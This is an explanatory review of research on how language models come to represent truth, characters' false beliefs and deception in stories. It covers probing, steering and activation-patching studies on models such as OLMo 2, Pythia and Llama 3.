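An incentive doesn't guarantee that a model can learn to respond to it, so Ravfogel and colleagues also trained models on these sequences. They used transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. An operation called attention lets a transformer use its activations at earlier tokens when it processes a later one. The simplest model had one layer, and its attention took a plain average over the tokens so far.

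This model detects falsehood by cancellation. When it reads "France", it adds a component for the expected attribute, Paris, and subtracts one for France itself. When it reads "Paris", it subtracts a component for Paris and adds one for its subject, France. If the pair is true, the components largely cancel. With "France Lima" they don't, because Lima belongs to Peru. The activation vector is therefore longer after a false pair than after a true one.

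Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence by rescaling each vector of activations to a fixed length. Suppose the part of the vector that favours "Tokyo" has size 0.8 in both cases, but the whole vector has length 1 after a true pair and 2 after a false one. Rescaling the whole vector to length 1 leaves the Tokyo part at 0.8 after the true pair but shrinks it to 0.4 after the false one, so the model predicts "Tokyo" confidently only if the first pair was true.

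The same normalisation step lets a linear probe detect whether a pair is true. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in a model with this structure, a flat boundary separates true from false pairs at the first attribute with normalisation but not without it. In a one-layer model that they trained in full, including its attention, probes did no better than chance before normalisation and succeeded after it.

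The fully trained models learned in two phases. With 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true sequences, a model memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 batches. It then confidently predicted the correct attribute even in random sequences. A linear representation of truth appeared only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and it appeared quite suddenly. At about the same time, the model became less confident after a false pair. The mechanism requires this order, since a model can't detect that "France Lima" is wrong before it has learned that France goes with Paris.

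The representation took longer to emerge when false sequences were rarer, but it still emerged when 99.9% of sequences were true. At that rate, by the formula above, knowing T saves only about 0.01 bits per sequence. So even a very small reduction in loss can be enough for a model to learn the representation, at least when it has almost nothing else to learn. A model trained on the internet has a vast number of other things to learn, many of which would reduce its loss by more.

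### Does real text offer the same reward?

Ravfogel and colleagues found evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text. They used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the labels were "certain-false". Two events from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent.

This supports the hypothesis only weakly. The labels mark events that did not happen, such as a meeting that never took place, and an article can report this accurately. The effect is also small. If one event in an article is certain-false, the chance that another event is also certain-false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%. On these figures, knowing one label would reduce uncertainty about the next by only about 0.0003 bits on average, although evidence could build up over a long article.

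The tests on pretrained models are more informative. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B sentences about which language a person speaks, each preceded by other sentences of the same kind. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. They then computed a "truth direction", the difference between the model's average activations for true and false sentences, and added a multiple of it to the activations at one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. But a model could become less truthful after false sentences by learning that errors tend to occur together, without representing anyone who makes them.

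The researchers also examined Pythia 6.9B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training. The share of facts it had memorised rose from under 1% at step 1,000 to 55% at step 10,000 and 88% at the end. Over the same period, a probe for the truth of the preceding text improved from 0.47 to 0.67 and then 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Memorisation rose faster, as in the small models, but there was no sudden second phase. The researchers also found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds gradually over many layers. The incentive may carry over to large models, but this mechanism probably doesn't.

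### Truthful and untruthful personas

An earlier explanation gives the speaker a larger role. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) note that the internet contains both the US Centers for Disease Control, which says COVID vaccines are safe, and InfoWars, which says they can trigger cancer. They propose that truthful sources resemble one another, for instance in their formality and the facts they agree on. A model can then group these sources into a truthful persona, infer from a prompt whether that persona is speaking, and answer accordingly.

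Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a small model trained to follow instructions, with questions that many people on the internet answer wrongly. They used a probe to predict, from Alpaca's activations on the question alone, whether its answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score was about 65%, modestly better than random guessing. Since Alpaca had not yet written an answer, they suggest that the probe picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

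Next, they trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that were factually unrelated. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after it. Training on untruthful answers instead reduced the figure to 10%. Human raters judged fewer answers truthful but found the same pattern, with 32%, 58% and 7%. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not improve truthfulness, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. However, some of the gain may come from learning to answer "no", which is often the right answer in this set of questions.

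For a cleaner test, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic. Each equation came from a named agent, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 for a truthful agent and 1 for an untruthful one. In one version of the data, some agents were truthful about nearly all operators and others about almost none. In the other version, each agent was truthful about some operators but not others, so there was no general truthful persona.

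The models generalised as the hypothesis predicts. When the data contained a truthful persona, a model predicted true answers from a truthful agent and false answers from an untruthful one about an operator that the agent had never used in the data. Without the persona, this pattern disappeared, and the model predicted false answers even from the most truthful agent.

Just before the model wrote an answer, probes could recover the true answer with 92–100% accuracy and the false one with 79–96%, whichever kind of agent was speaking. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached only 24–48%. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected one. Writing a liar's lines well requires something similar, because the model has to keep the facts available while the character denies them.

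### Updating a suspicion

In a story, suspicion usually builds up from small signs, and Bayes' rule gives the right way to combine them. Suppose a model reads the letter story from Tom's side. In similar scenes, 10% of characters in Mara's position are hiding something. Tom mentions his brother, and Mara changes the subject. Let's say that characters do this 30% of the time if they are hiding something and 5% of the time if they aren't, so the cue is six times likelier from liars. Then:

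P(hiding | cue) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.03 / 0.075 = 40%

A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise the probability to 80%.

The update improves later predictions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Mara burns some paper in the next scene if she is hiding something, and a 1% chance if she isn't. A model that updated on the cue gives the burning a probability of 8.6%, and one that didn't gives it 2.9%. If she burns the paper, the first model's prediction loss is about 1.6 bits lower than the second's. If she doesn't, it is about 0.09 bits higher, because the first model gave the burning a higher probability. On average, the update reduces the loss on that event by about 0.06 bits.

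Transformers can learn to represent probabilities of this kind. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated text from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. A reader who knows the process but can't see its state can work out the probability of each state from the tokens so far. These probabilities make up a belief state, which the reader updates by Bayes' rule after each new token.

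In one experiment, the process had three hidden states, so every belief state was a point in a triangle. The points an ideal reader can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the tokens alone, then fitted a linear map from its activations to the ideal beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed, so the fractal was not just an artifact of the fitting.

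Another experiment, closer to the problem of a secret, trained a transformer on a process that emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help the model predict the second, but the model needs it to predict the third. The trained transformer kept such distinctions. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Similarly, the letter in Mara's pocket may not change the next sentence, in which she fills the kettle, but it changes what she says at noon.

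These processes had at most five hidden states and three kinds of token. Shai and colleagues expect that a model of natural language would have to compress its beliefs heavily, since the possible states of the world far outnumber its activations. They also did not test whether the model uses the beliefs they decoded.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, moved the test closer to real language by having a language model write ordinary-looking text while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the steering switched to a neighbouring one about every 20 tokens. A small transformer then learned from the text alone. From its activations, a probe identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76% for an ideal observer that knew the full process. The match with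 the ideal observer's beliefs was moderate (R² = 0.49).

However, a control model reached 0.41 on the same text, even though it was trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven. Much of the first model's success therefore came from recognising the traces each direction left in recent words, and only a little from learning how the hidden state tends to change. For deceit, the first skill would be like noticing a shifty manner, and the second like expecting a liar to cover up the lie later.

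*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on the text of real stories could predict how happy, sad or frightening a language model would rate the story after each sentence. Steering the activations shifted the ratings as expected. This is good evidence that large models update beliefs about latent variables while reading. But writers usually want readers to notice a story's overall mood.

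### Secrets without clues

These improvements in prediction all depend on clues. If Mara is equally likely to change the subject whether or not she has the letter, her changing it leaves the probability that she has it at 10%. If she conceals the letter perfectly, every sentence before the reveal is equally likely whether or not she has it, and no reader can make a better estimate than the general rate of such secrets. Training then doesn't reward a model for predicting differently for Mara than for an honest character in the same scene.

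Loss on later text can still affect what a model stores from earlier text. To predict the last chapter, a transformer uses attention to draw on its activations from previous chapters within its context window. If those activations lack a useful detail, the loss on the last chapter is higher, and training adjusts how the model processes the earlier text. This happened in Ravfogel and colleagues' larger models. In four of five training runs with three layers, the model represented truth at the first attribute and then copied it forward. That representation couldn't help predict the next token, which was a random subject, but it helped two tokens later.

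This can't give a model information about a secret that the text hasn't yet hinted at, because a transformer of this kind has no access to later text. It can make the model retain details that might matter, such as a letter that arrived at 8:40 and was still unread at 8:50. Sheppard's secret isn't perfectly hidden, because his narrative contains the missing ten minutes. A model that stored them would be better able to predict the text when Poirot starts asking about the time.

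### Cheap cues and missing motives

The formula for H₂ measures how much a hidden bit helps prediction, however the model obtains it. If an author writes "Mara lied", or gives every liar in the book a thin smile, a model can get the bit from a word or two. Working out what Mara wants would then add no further benefit from that bit. Ravfogel and colleagues excluded such shortcuts by using the same words in true and random sequences, so that a model could tell them apart only by knowing the facts. Joshi and colleagues did not exclude them in their tests on Alpaca, and they caution that the features behind a truthful persona might be superficial. In ordinary fiction, training rewards a deeper inference only to the extent that simple cues fail.

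Truthfulness is also different from motive. Ravfogel and colleagues' false sequences are random, and nobody gains from them. Joshi and colleagues' untruthful persona includes people who sincerely believe that vaccines cause cancer. In Andreas's terms, those people have false beliefs and say what they believe. Mara has a true belief about the post but contradicts it because of what she wants Tom to do. A model could separate true statements from false ones perfectly and still treat her like someone who had never seen the letter.

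In principle, prediction also rewards tracking the speaker's motive. In the random sequences, knowing that a statement is false doesn't help a model guess which falsehood comes next. With 512 possible attributes, the loss on each falsehood is 9 bits. Real lies are less random because liars choose them for a purpose. If a speaker's motive narrowed the options to eight equally likely lies, a model that knew the motive would have a loss of 3 bits instead of 9. With one lie in a hundred statements, this would lower the average loss by 0.06 bits per statement, nearly as much as the 0.08 bits from knowing whether each statement is true. But neither artificial dataset contains speakers who choose a falsehood for its effect on someone else, so the experiments can't show whether a model would learn to track motives.

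## Does training on text alone teach models that a character can hold a false belief?

To represent Mara's wish to mislead Tom, a model must be able to represent that Tom may be wrong about something the story has made plain. Researchers have tested this simpler ability on dozens of models. The most useful results for this question come from base models and from copies saved during pretraining, because a finished chatbot's score reflects both pretraining and post-training.

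The tests are also relevant to an older hypothesis that exposure to language helps teach children to reason about other minds. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) cites studies that link children's success on false-belief tasks to their command of negation, verbs such as "think" and the clauses that follow those verbs. A language model trained only on text is an extreme case because it can't learn from seeing the world or interacting with people.

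### Where will Ed look for his keys?

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised a famous version of the task in the early 1980s. In their story, Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and she moves it to a green one while he is at the playground. When the researchers asked where Maxi would look on his return, none of the children aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57% of those aged four to six did, as did 86% of those aged six to nine.

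Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave language models 192 short passages with the same structure. In one of them, Ed comes home, puts his keys in the hall and leaves his bag in the study. Seana then moves the keys to the study. Ed sees her do this in the true-belief version but not in the false-belief version. The passage stops mid-sentence, at either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the", and the model has to predict the next word. This suits base models well because it is what they are trained to do in pretraining.

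The score compares the probabilities of the two places:

log-odds = log P(hall) − log P(study)

If a model gives "hall" a probability of 12% and "study" 3%, the base-2 log-odds of "hall" over "study" are +2, and the model counts as having answered "hall". That answer is correct if Ed missed the move and wrong if he watched it.

The 192 passages come from 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. The versions vary what Ed saw, how the last sentence begins, and which place appears first and which appears last. A model that always named the last place mentioned would therefore score 50%. A model that always named the keys' real location would also score 50%, because it would get only the true-belief passages right.

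Like Tom in the doormat version of the letter story, Ed has a false belief, but nobody is trying to deceive him.

### Forty-one open models

Trott and colleagues tested 41 models that anyone can download. In 14 of them, the log-odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. This is a fairly weak standard. A model with log-odds of +3 when Ed missed the move and +1 when he watched it would count as sensitive to what Ed knows, but it would still predict the wrong room when he watched.

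Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above chance. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with about 82.7% for 613 people who each read one passage. The top scorers were versions of OLMo 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and they included the base model, which had not been trained to be an assistant.

Size was the only property that reliably predicted accuracy across the sample. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher on average. But the trend was loose. OLMo 2 13B scored higher than OLMo 2 32B, and none of seven other large models that the researchers ran separately scored above 73.4%.

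Trott and colleagues also found that none of the 41 models produced probabilities that fully accounted for people's answers. Knowing whether the character had seen the move still helped predict what people would say, even after the researchers controlled for each model's log-odds. They conclude that the statistics of language can teach some sensitivity to belief, but that people may well rely on something more. This supports a modest form of the language hypothesis, though a model's ability to learn something from text doesn't show that children learn it the same way.

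### When the ability appears

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave the same passages to copies of models saved throughout pretraining. They compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older model family with far shorter training.

| Model | Tokens read in pretraining | Accuracy over pretraining |
|---|---|---|
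| Pythia, up to 12B | 0.3 trillion | Stayed around chance at every size |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | Little improvement |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | Improved late |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | Improved late, and the most |

Pythia 12B is almost as large as OLMo 2 13B but was trained on about a seventeenth as much text. OLMo 2 1B was trained on plenty of text but was too small to benefit much. So a model seems to need both size and data. Trott and colleagues found no separate effect of data, but they compared fully trained models from different families, which makes such an effect harder to detect.

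In a parallel study, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models on the same passages and tracked OLMo 2 through its training. The 7B model passed 80% on a broad grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but it needed at least 300 billion to score consistently above chance on the false-belief passages. Pythia was trained on about that much text in total, so its training may have ended too soon.

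Ravfogel and colleagues also studied Pythia 6.9B, and by the end of its training they could decode from it fairly well whether the preceding text was true. But the model performed at about chance on the test about Ed and his keys. Although probes and predictions measure different things, the contrast suggests that a model can separate true statements from false ones well before it can work out what each character knows.

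OLMo 2 probably didn't succeed by memorising the answers. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched its training data, which its developers publish, for the test passages. The web crawl contained seven hits for pages that host the dataset, but the crawler had captured none of the passages. The model may still have learned from other versions of the general plot, which are common in psychology textbooks and on websites. The researchers suggest pretraining a model on text without those versions to see how much they contribute.

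These models also learn inefficiently. OLMo 2's scores rose above chance only after training on far more words than a person encounters in a lifetime.

### What the word "thinks" does

OLMo 2 13B's accuracy, averaged over pretraining, was 68% on false-belief passages that ended with "thinks" but only 30%, well below chance, on those that ended with a phrase like "goes to get". Without "thinks", the model tended to predict that Ed would go to where the keys actually were. By the end of pretraining, its accuracy on the passages without "thinks" had risen to slightly above chance.

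Kouwenhoven and colleagues report the accuracy of four sizes of OLMo 2 at the final pretraining checkpoint. Their figures are easier to interpret as the share of passages in which the model chose the original place, which is the hall in Ed's case. A model that always answered correctly would choose it 100% of the time when Ed missed the move and 0% when he watched, a gap of 100 points.

| OLMo 2 base model | "Thinks": missed the move | "Thinks": watched | Gap | "Goes to get": missed the move | "Goes to get": watched | Gap |
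|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 29% | 25% | 4 | 25% | 23% | 2 |
| 7B | 56% | 31% | 25 | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| 13B | 94% | 81% | 13 | 54% | 10% | 44 |
| 32B | 98% | 65% | 33 | 83% | 25% | 58 |

When the last sentence used "thinks", the 13B model predicted that Ed was wrong about where the keys were in 94% of the stories in which he hadn't seen Seana move them, but also in 81% of those in which he had watched her do it. A researcher who tested only false beliefs would have credited the model with much more understanding than it had.

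The right-hand side of the table is better evidence of belief tracking. No verb in those passages suggests a mistake, but the two larger models still predicted far more often that Ed would go to the old place if he had missed the move. Averaged over both endings, the 32B model's gap is about 46 points, compared with roughly 65 for humans, whose accuracy was 82.7%.

The bias makes sense given how people use the word "thinks". If someone says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store", the listener may suspect that Bo didn't go, because a speaker who was sure would have said "knows". Writers likewise tend to use "thinks" where a belief and the facts may differ. A model that learns this association can predict many false beliefs from the verb, without working out what the character saw. The word "lied" offers a similar shortcut.

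Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether the cue causally affects the answers by steering the post-trained version of OLMo 2 7B. Using 11 scenarios, they subtracted the model's activations on "goes to get" endings from those on matching "thinks" endings, then applied the difference to the twelfth scenario. Adding the difference to passages without "thinks" made the model better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, and subtracting it had the opposite effects. So the model has an internal signal associated with "thinks" that can push it to answer as if the character were mistaken, whatever the character saw.

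In Trott and colleagues' data, people also chose the original place more often after "thinks", and the size of this bias was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models. Language statistics could therefore explain how people respond to the verb, but not how strongly they respond to what the character saw.

Post-training has mixed effects. Rivière and colleagues found that OLMo 2 13B handled false beliefs without the verb much better after its developers trained it on example answers and on preferences between answers. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training made the 32B model worse on true beliefs, and that further training in step-by-step reasoning made models across their sample more dependent on the verb.

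### Keeping track of the scene

To work out where Ed thinks his keys are, a model presumably has to know where they were, where they are now and who moved them. Rivière and colleagues tested this knowledge with factual endings, such as "At the end of the story, the keys were in the". OLMo 2 13B learned to answer questions about location before it learned the false-belief task, and it answered them better. We would expect this order if the model infers a character's beliefs from a representation of the scene.

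The model gave stranger answers to questions about the characters. Seana moved the keys, so she always knows where they are, but the model tended to favour the hall when completing passages that ended "Seana thinks the keys are in the". It was also more likely to place Seana's belief in the hall if Ed had missed the move, although what he knows doesn't affect what she believes. When asked who first put the keys in the hall, the model leaned towards Seana rather than Ed, even when the researchers reworded the questions to match one another closely.

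These mistakes matter more for stories about liars than the overall score does. A reader of the letter story has to keep Mara's knowledge separate from Tom's. A model that attributes one character's ignorance to another could detect that somebody in the story is mistaken and still lose track of who is deceiving whom. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that models solve false-belief tasks partly with general mechanisms for detecting a divergence from reality. That would fit this pattern.

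### The argument over validity

Well before these studies, researchers were arguing about whether such tests measure theory of mind in models. In 2023, Michal Kosinski suggested that the ability may have emerged spontaneously in language models. GPT-3.5 got 93% of Kosinski's false-belief tasks right, a score that *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) compares to a nine-year-old's.

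Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied by changing small details. In one story, John puts a cat in a glass chest and leaves, and Mark moves it to a transparent plastic box. When John comes back, he can see the cat. GPT-3.5 still assigned a 94% probability to John thinking the cat was in the chest, and it made the same kind of error when the story added that he looked carefully around the room. Like OLMo 2 with "thinks", it predicted a mistake by someone who had the information to avoid it. But it also assigned a 90% probability to John looking in the chest when the sentence contained no belief verb, so the verb can't fully explain the error. The familiar plot probably contributes too.

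Kosinski then had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new tasks. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do. In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced ExploreToM, a program that generates unfamiliar stories meant to be hard for models. An unpublished test can't be in the training data, although its plot may resemble something that is.

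### What stronger models can do

The open models in the checkpoint studies are small, so their scores don't show what the strongest systems can do. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave stories based on the classic task to GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek's R1. All three answered every question correctly, including those about what one character thought another believed.

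De Haan and colleagues also wrote new stories using the principles behind Ullman's alterations, so that the models couldn't have seen them before. The models passed most of these, but nearly all of them failed two kinds. GPT-5 got half marks on one kind and zero on the other. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, and in its reasoning it called the story a "classic false belief task". The researchers think such stories are hard because the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. They may be right, but Claude's description suggests that the familiar plot also played a part. There were only two stories of each kind, so the exact scores mean little.

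Models do worse when the stories are randomly generated or longer. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, built a program that moves characters between rooms at random and asks where one character thinks another is. GPT-4 and R1 scored 100% on the classic false-belief story, but 75% and 87% on random stories of the same length. On stories of 100 events, with questions about what one character thinks a second believes about a third, GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-4 by only 9%, though it is about two years newer. The models did better when asked for the same location as a plain fact, so length alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

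Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, replaced stories with a game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a surgeon and the other a chef, and the words are "scalpel", "whisk", "knife" and "house". The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If each knows the other's profession, both should pick "knife", which suits them both.
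- If the surgeon knows about the chef but the chef doesn't know about the surgeon, both should pick "whisk".
- If neither knows about the other, both should pick "house", which has nothing to do with either.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models made it only 20–30% of the time in the second, often because the player who knew more didn't account for what the other player didn't know. When neither player knew anything about the other, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to think about what its partner knew.

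So a strong model can use another agent's ignorance to choose its own action, which goes well beyond finishing a sentence about Ed. We can't tell from these scores how much of that ability came from pretraining, because the models also went through extensive post-training. Although OLMo 2 is a weaker model, it remains better evidence of what pretraining teaches.

### Do people fail too?

One reply to the critics is that people also make mistakes on these tests, so a model's errors don't prove that it lacks theory of mind. This reply has some merit, since people got about one in six of Trott and colleagues' passages wrong, and the word "thinks" misled them too. People are also prone to the curse of knowledge, in which what they know affects their estimate of what someone else knows. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a false-belief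 story to test GPT-5 for this bias and found none. GPT-5 gave almost 100% to the place where the character wrongly believed the object to be.

But the reply doesn't apply to every error. The word "thinks" biases people about as much as it biases a middling model, and larger models tended to have stronger biases. Twelve students averaged 96% on Getachew and Saparov's random stories. A person who forgets which room Alice went into also makes a different kind of mistake from a model that predicts John will think the cat is in a glass chest when he can see that the chest is empty.

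The reply needs human scores on the altered stories themselves. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports the critics' view that people would "likely" not be sensitive to changes such as the material of a container. That seems right for the glass chest but is less clear for Adu's flower, since a person might reasonably answer that Adu would glance at the chest first, out of habit, before noticing the flower on the suitcase.

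## How does a model keep a character's belief apart from the facts?

To answer a question about what Tom thinks, a model has to use his version of the morning rather than the true one. Test scores can't show how a model does this, so researchers have looked inside open models, first with probes and later by copying activations from one story into another.

### Noor's milk pitcher

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) is an early study of this kind. In one of its stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk while Noor is busy. Noor sees this happen in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers followed the story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and gave it two labels, one for whether it was true in the story and one for whether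 it was true as far as Noor knew.

They trained separate probes for both labels on each attention head of Mistral 7B Instruct, a small chat model. Each layer of a transformer has many of these heads, which gather information from earlier tokens independently of one another. Probes on many heads identified whether the statement was true for the reader. Probes on most heads identified Noor's belief no better than guessing would (50%), but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

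Whether a statement matches Noor's belief is a good target because no single word determines it. The almond statement matches her belief if she saw the swap and contradicts it if she didn't, and the oat statement does the reverse. A linear probe on averaged word vectors couldn't sort all four combinations correctly, because it can only add up evidence from separate words, and here the meaning of one word depends on another.

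Zhu and colleagues also steered the model. Adding the direction for the character's belief alone had almost no effect, even though probes could decode that belief. A direction pointing towards statements that were true for the character but false for the reader worked better. It came from a probe that predicted both labels at once.

As with OLMo 2, the results are easiest to understand by looking at how often the model chose the answer that matched an outdated belief. A larger gap between the two conditions is better.

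| What the model had to infer | Steering | Belief outdated | Belief up to date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, from what the character saw | None | 33% | 5% | 28 |
| | Added | 66% | 15% | 51 |
| Action, from what the character saw | None | 30% | 8% | 22 |
| | Added | 41% | 12% | 29 |
| Belief, from the character's action | None | 22% | 9% | 13 |
| | Added | 44% | 39% | 5 |

On the first task, steering made the model much better at telling the two situations apart. On the last, it mostly made the model answer that characters were mistaken whether or not they were, much as the word "thinks" did in the tests about Ed and his keys. So what the probes detected affects the model's answers, but it isn't a clean representation of what the character believes.

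In a follow-up, Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues varied the model's size, its fine-tuning and the wording of the prompt. Probes worked better on larger models and on fine-tuned ones, but changes in wording could disrupt them. Probes could also detect the reader's knowledge in earlier layers than the character's belief. This would make sense if a model first works out the facts and then what each character has missed, but probes can't show that the second step depends on the first. Later studies tried to trace the model's computation.

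### How a model finds Carla's coffee

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces much of how a model does this for a very simple kind of story. In one example from the paper's dataset, CausalToM, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt asks what one of them believes a container holds, and tells the model to answer "unknown" if that character couldn't know. For the cup, the correct answer is "coffee" if the question is about Carla, and "unknown" if it is about Bob, unless the story adds that Bob can observe what Carla does.

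The main experiments used Llama 3 70B Instruct, which has 80 layers. The researchers found that the model gives each character, container and drink an ordering label, which records whether it came first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.

The model uses these labels in a pattern that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It stores one copy of a label with a piece of information and moves another copy to a later token. When the model has to use the information, attention matches the two copies and retrieves it.

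To answer the question about Carla and the cup, the model goes through four steps:

1. In layers 20–34, the activations at "Carla" and "cup" contain their labels, "second character" and "second container".
2. In layers 33–38, the activations at "coffee" contain copies of both labels, along with the coffee's own label, "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and by layer 34 copies of their labels have reached the last token of the prompt. Attention matches them to the copies at "coffee" and fetches the label "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
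4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses the label "second drink" to find the coffee and fetches the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

This seemingly roundabout way to find a word may help because a model processes a story before it reaches the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model can't prepare an answer to every possible question, so it helps to store facts where attention can retrieve them.

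### Testing the lookbacks

In the original story, the answer was "coffee". In the second story, Carla came first and filled her cup with tea, so the answer was "tea". The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the second story into the original. When they copied activations from after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories they tried, because those activations already contained the word.

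Copying the activations at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently made the model answer "beer". Nothing about Carla's cup explains that answer in either story, but we should expect it if those layers contain the label "first drink", since the first drink in the original story is Bob's beer.

The researchers also tested whether the lookback depends on two matching copies by swapping the labels at the characters and containers in layers 20–34. The answer changed only when they also held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the swap changed both copies, so they still matched.

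If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model has to include what she did in its representation of what Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues found that it does this with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. The model forms a label for the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy at that sentence, and sends another to the tokens that follow. Matching the two copies brings forward information about Carla, which the model uses to answer questions about Bob's beliefs.

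To test this, the researchers took a story in which the character couldn't see the other character's actions and patched in activations from a story in which the character could see them. If the patch works, the model's answer changes from "unknown" to the drink.

| Where the researchers patched | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10–23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
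| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, the two patches worked only when applied together. The model seems to match the copies of the label in those layers, so changing only one copy breaks the match. The researchers are less sure what the match retrieves. Based on experiments that blocked attention to particular sentences, their best guess is the observed character's ordering label.

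The same pattern of lookbacks appeared in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B, but the finding has been hard to extend to richer stories. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, none of the three models could answer consistently when one character observed another, though all of them could answer when nobody did. The researchers also tested stories like Noor's, where a character has a false belief. They found preliminary signs of lookbacks at similar layers, but the model stored the labels along different directions from those in CausalToM. A detector built on one set of stories might therefore fail on the other, even if the model solves both in the same way.

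### Anna's blue cup

In the CausalToM stories, nobody holds a false belief, because Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no idea. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied prompts in which a belief conflicts with the facts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

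Much of this work was on base models, so it is better evidence of what pretraining teaches than the CausalToM experiments are. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the base versions of Qwen2.5 14B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B gave the right colour 90–100% of the time.

Steele and colleagues tested whether a model stores "blue" together with a tag that marks it as Anna's belief. They used a selective form of activation patching, which copies only a few directions from one run to another. Training picks the directions that best change the answer. At the colour tokens, the directions that controlled Anna's believed colour also controlled the real colour, with 87–95% of the strength. The model therefore stores a colour in the same kind of place, which the researchers call a value slot, whether someone believes it or it is true.

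The model separates belief from fact at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues took a question that the model would normally answer with the object's real colour. They copied a few directions into its last token from another prompt, which was about what somebody believed about a different object in a different colour. The model then answered with the colour Anna believed it was every time, and never with the colour from the other prompt. So these directions select which version of the facts the answer draws on without carrying the colour itself, and the researchers call them a router.

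Deleting the router from an ordinary run of OLMo 2 7B reduced the model's accuracy about Anna's belief from 96% to 0%. A separate router selects the facts, and deleting it reduced accuracy about the real colour from 100% to 2%. This is strong evidence that the model uses these directions in ordinary runs.

A probe alone would have been misleading. In the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on the colour words perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones, but swapping the value slot at those words changed answers about belief and answers about reality alike. The selection that determined the answer happened at a later token.

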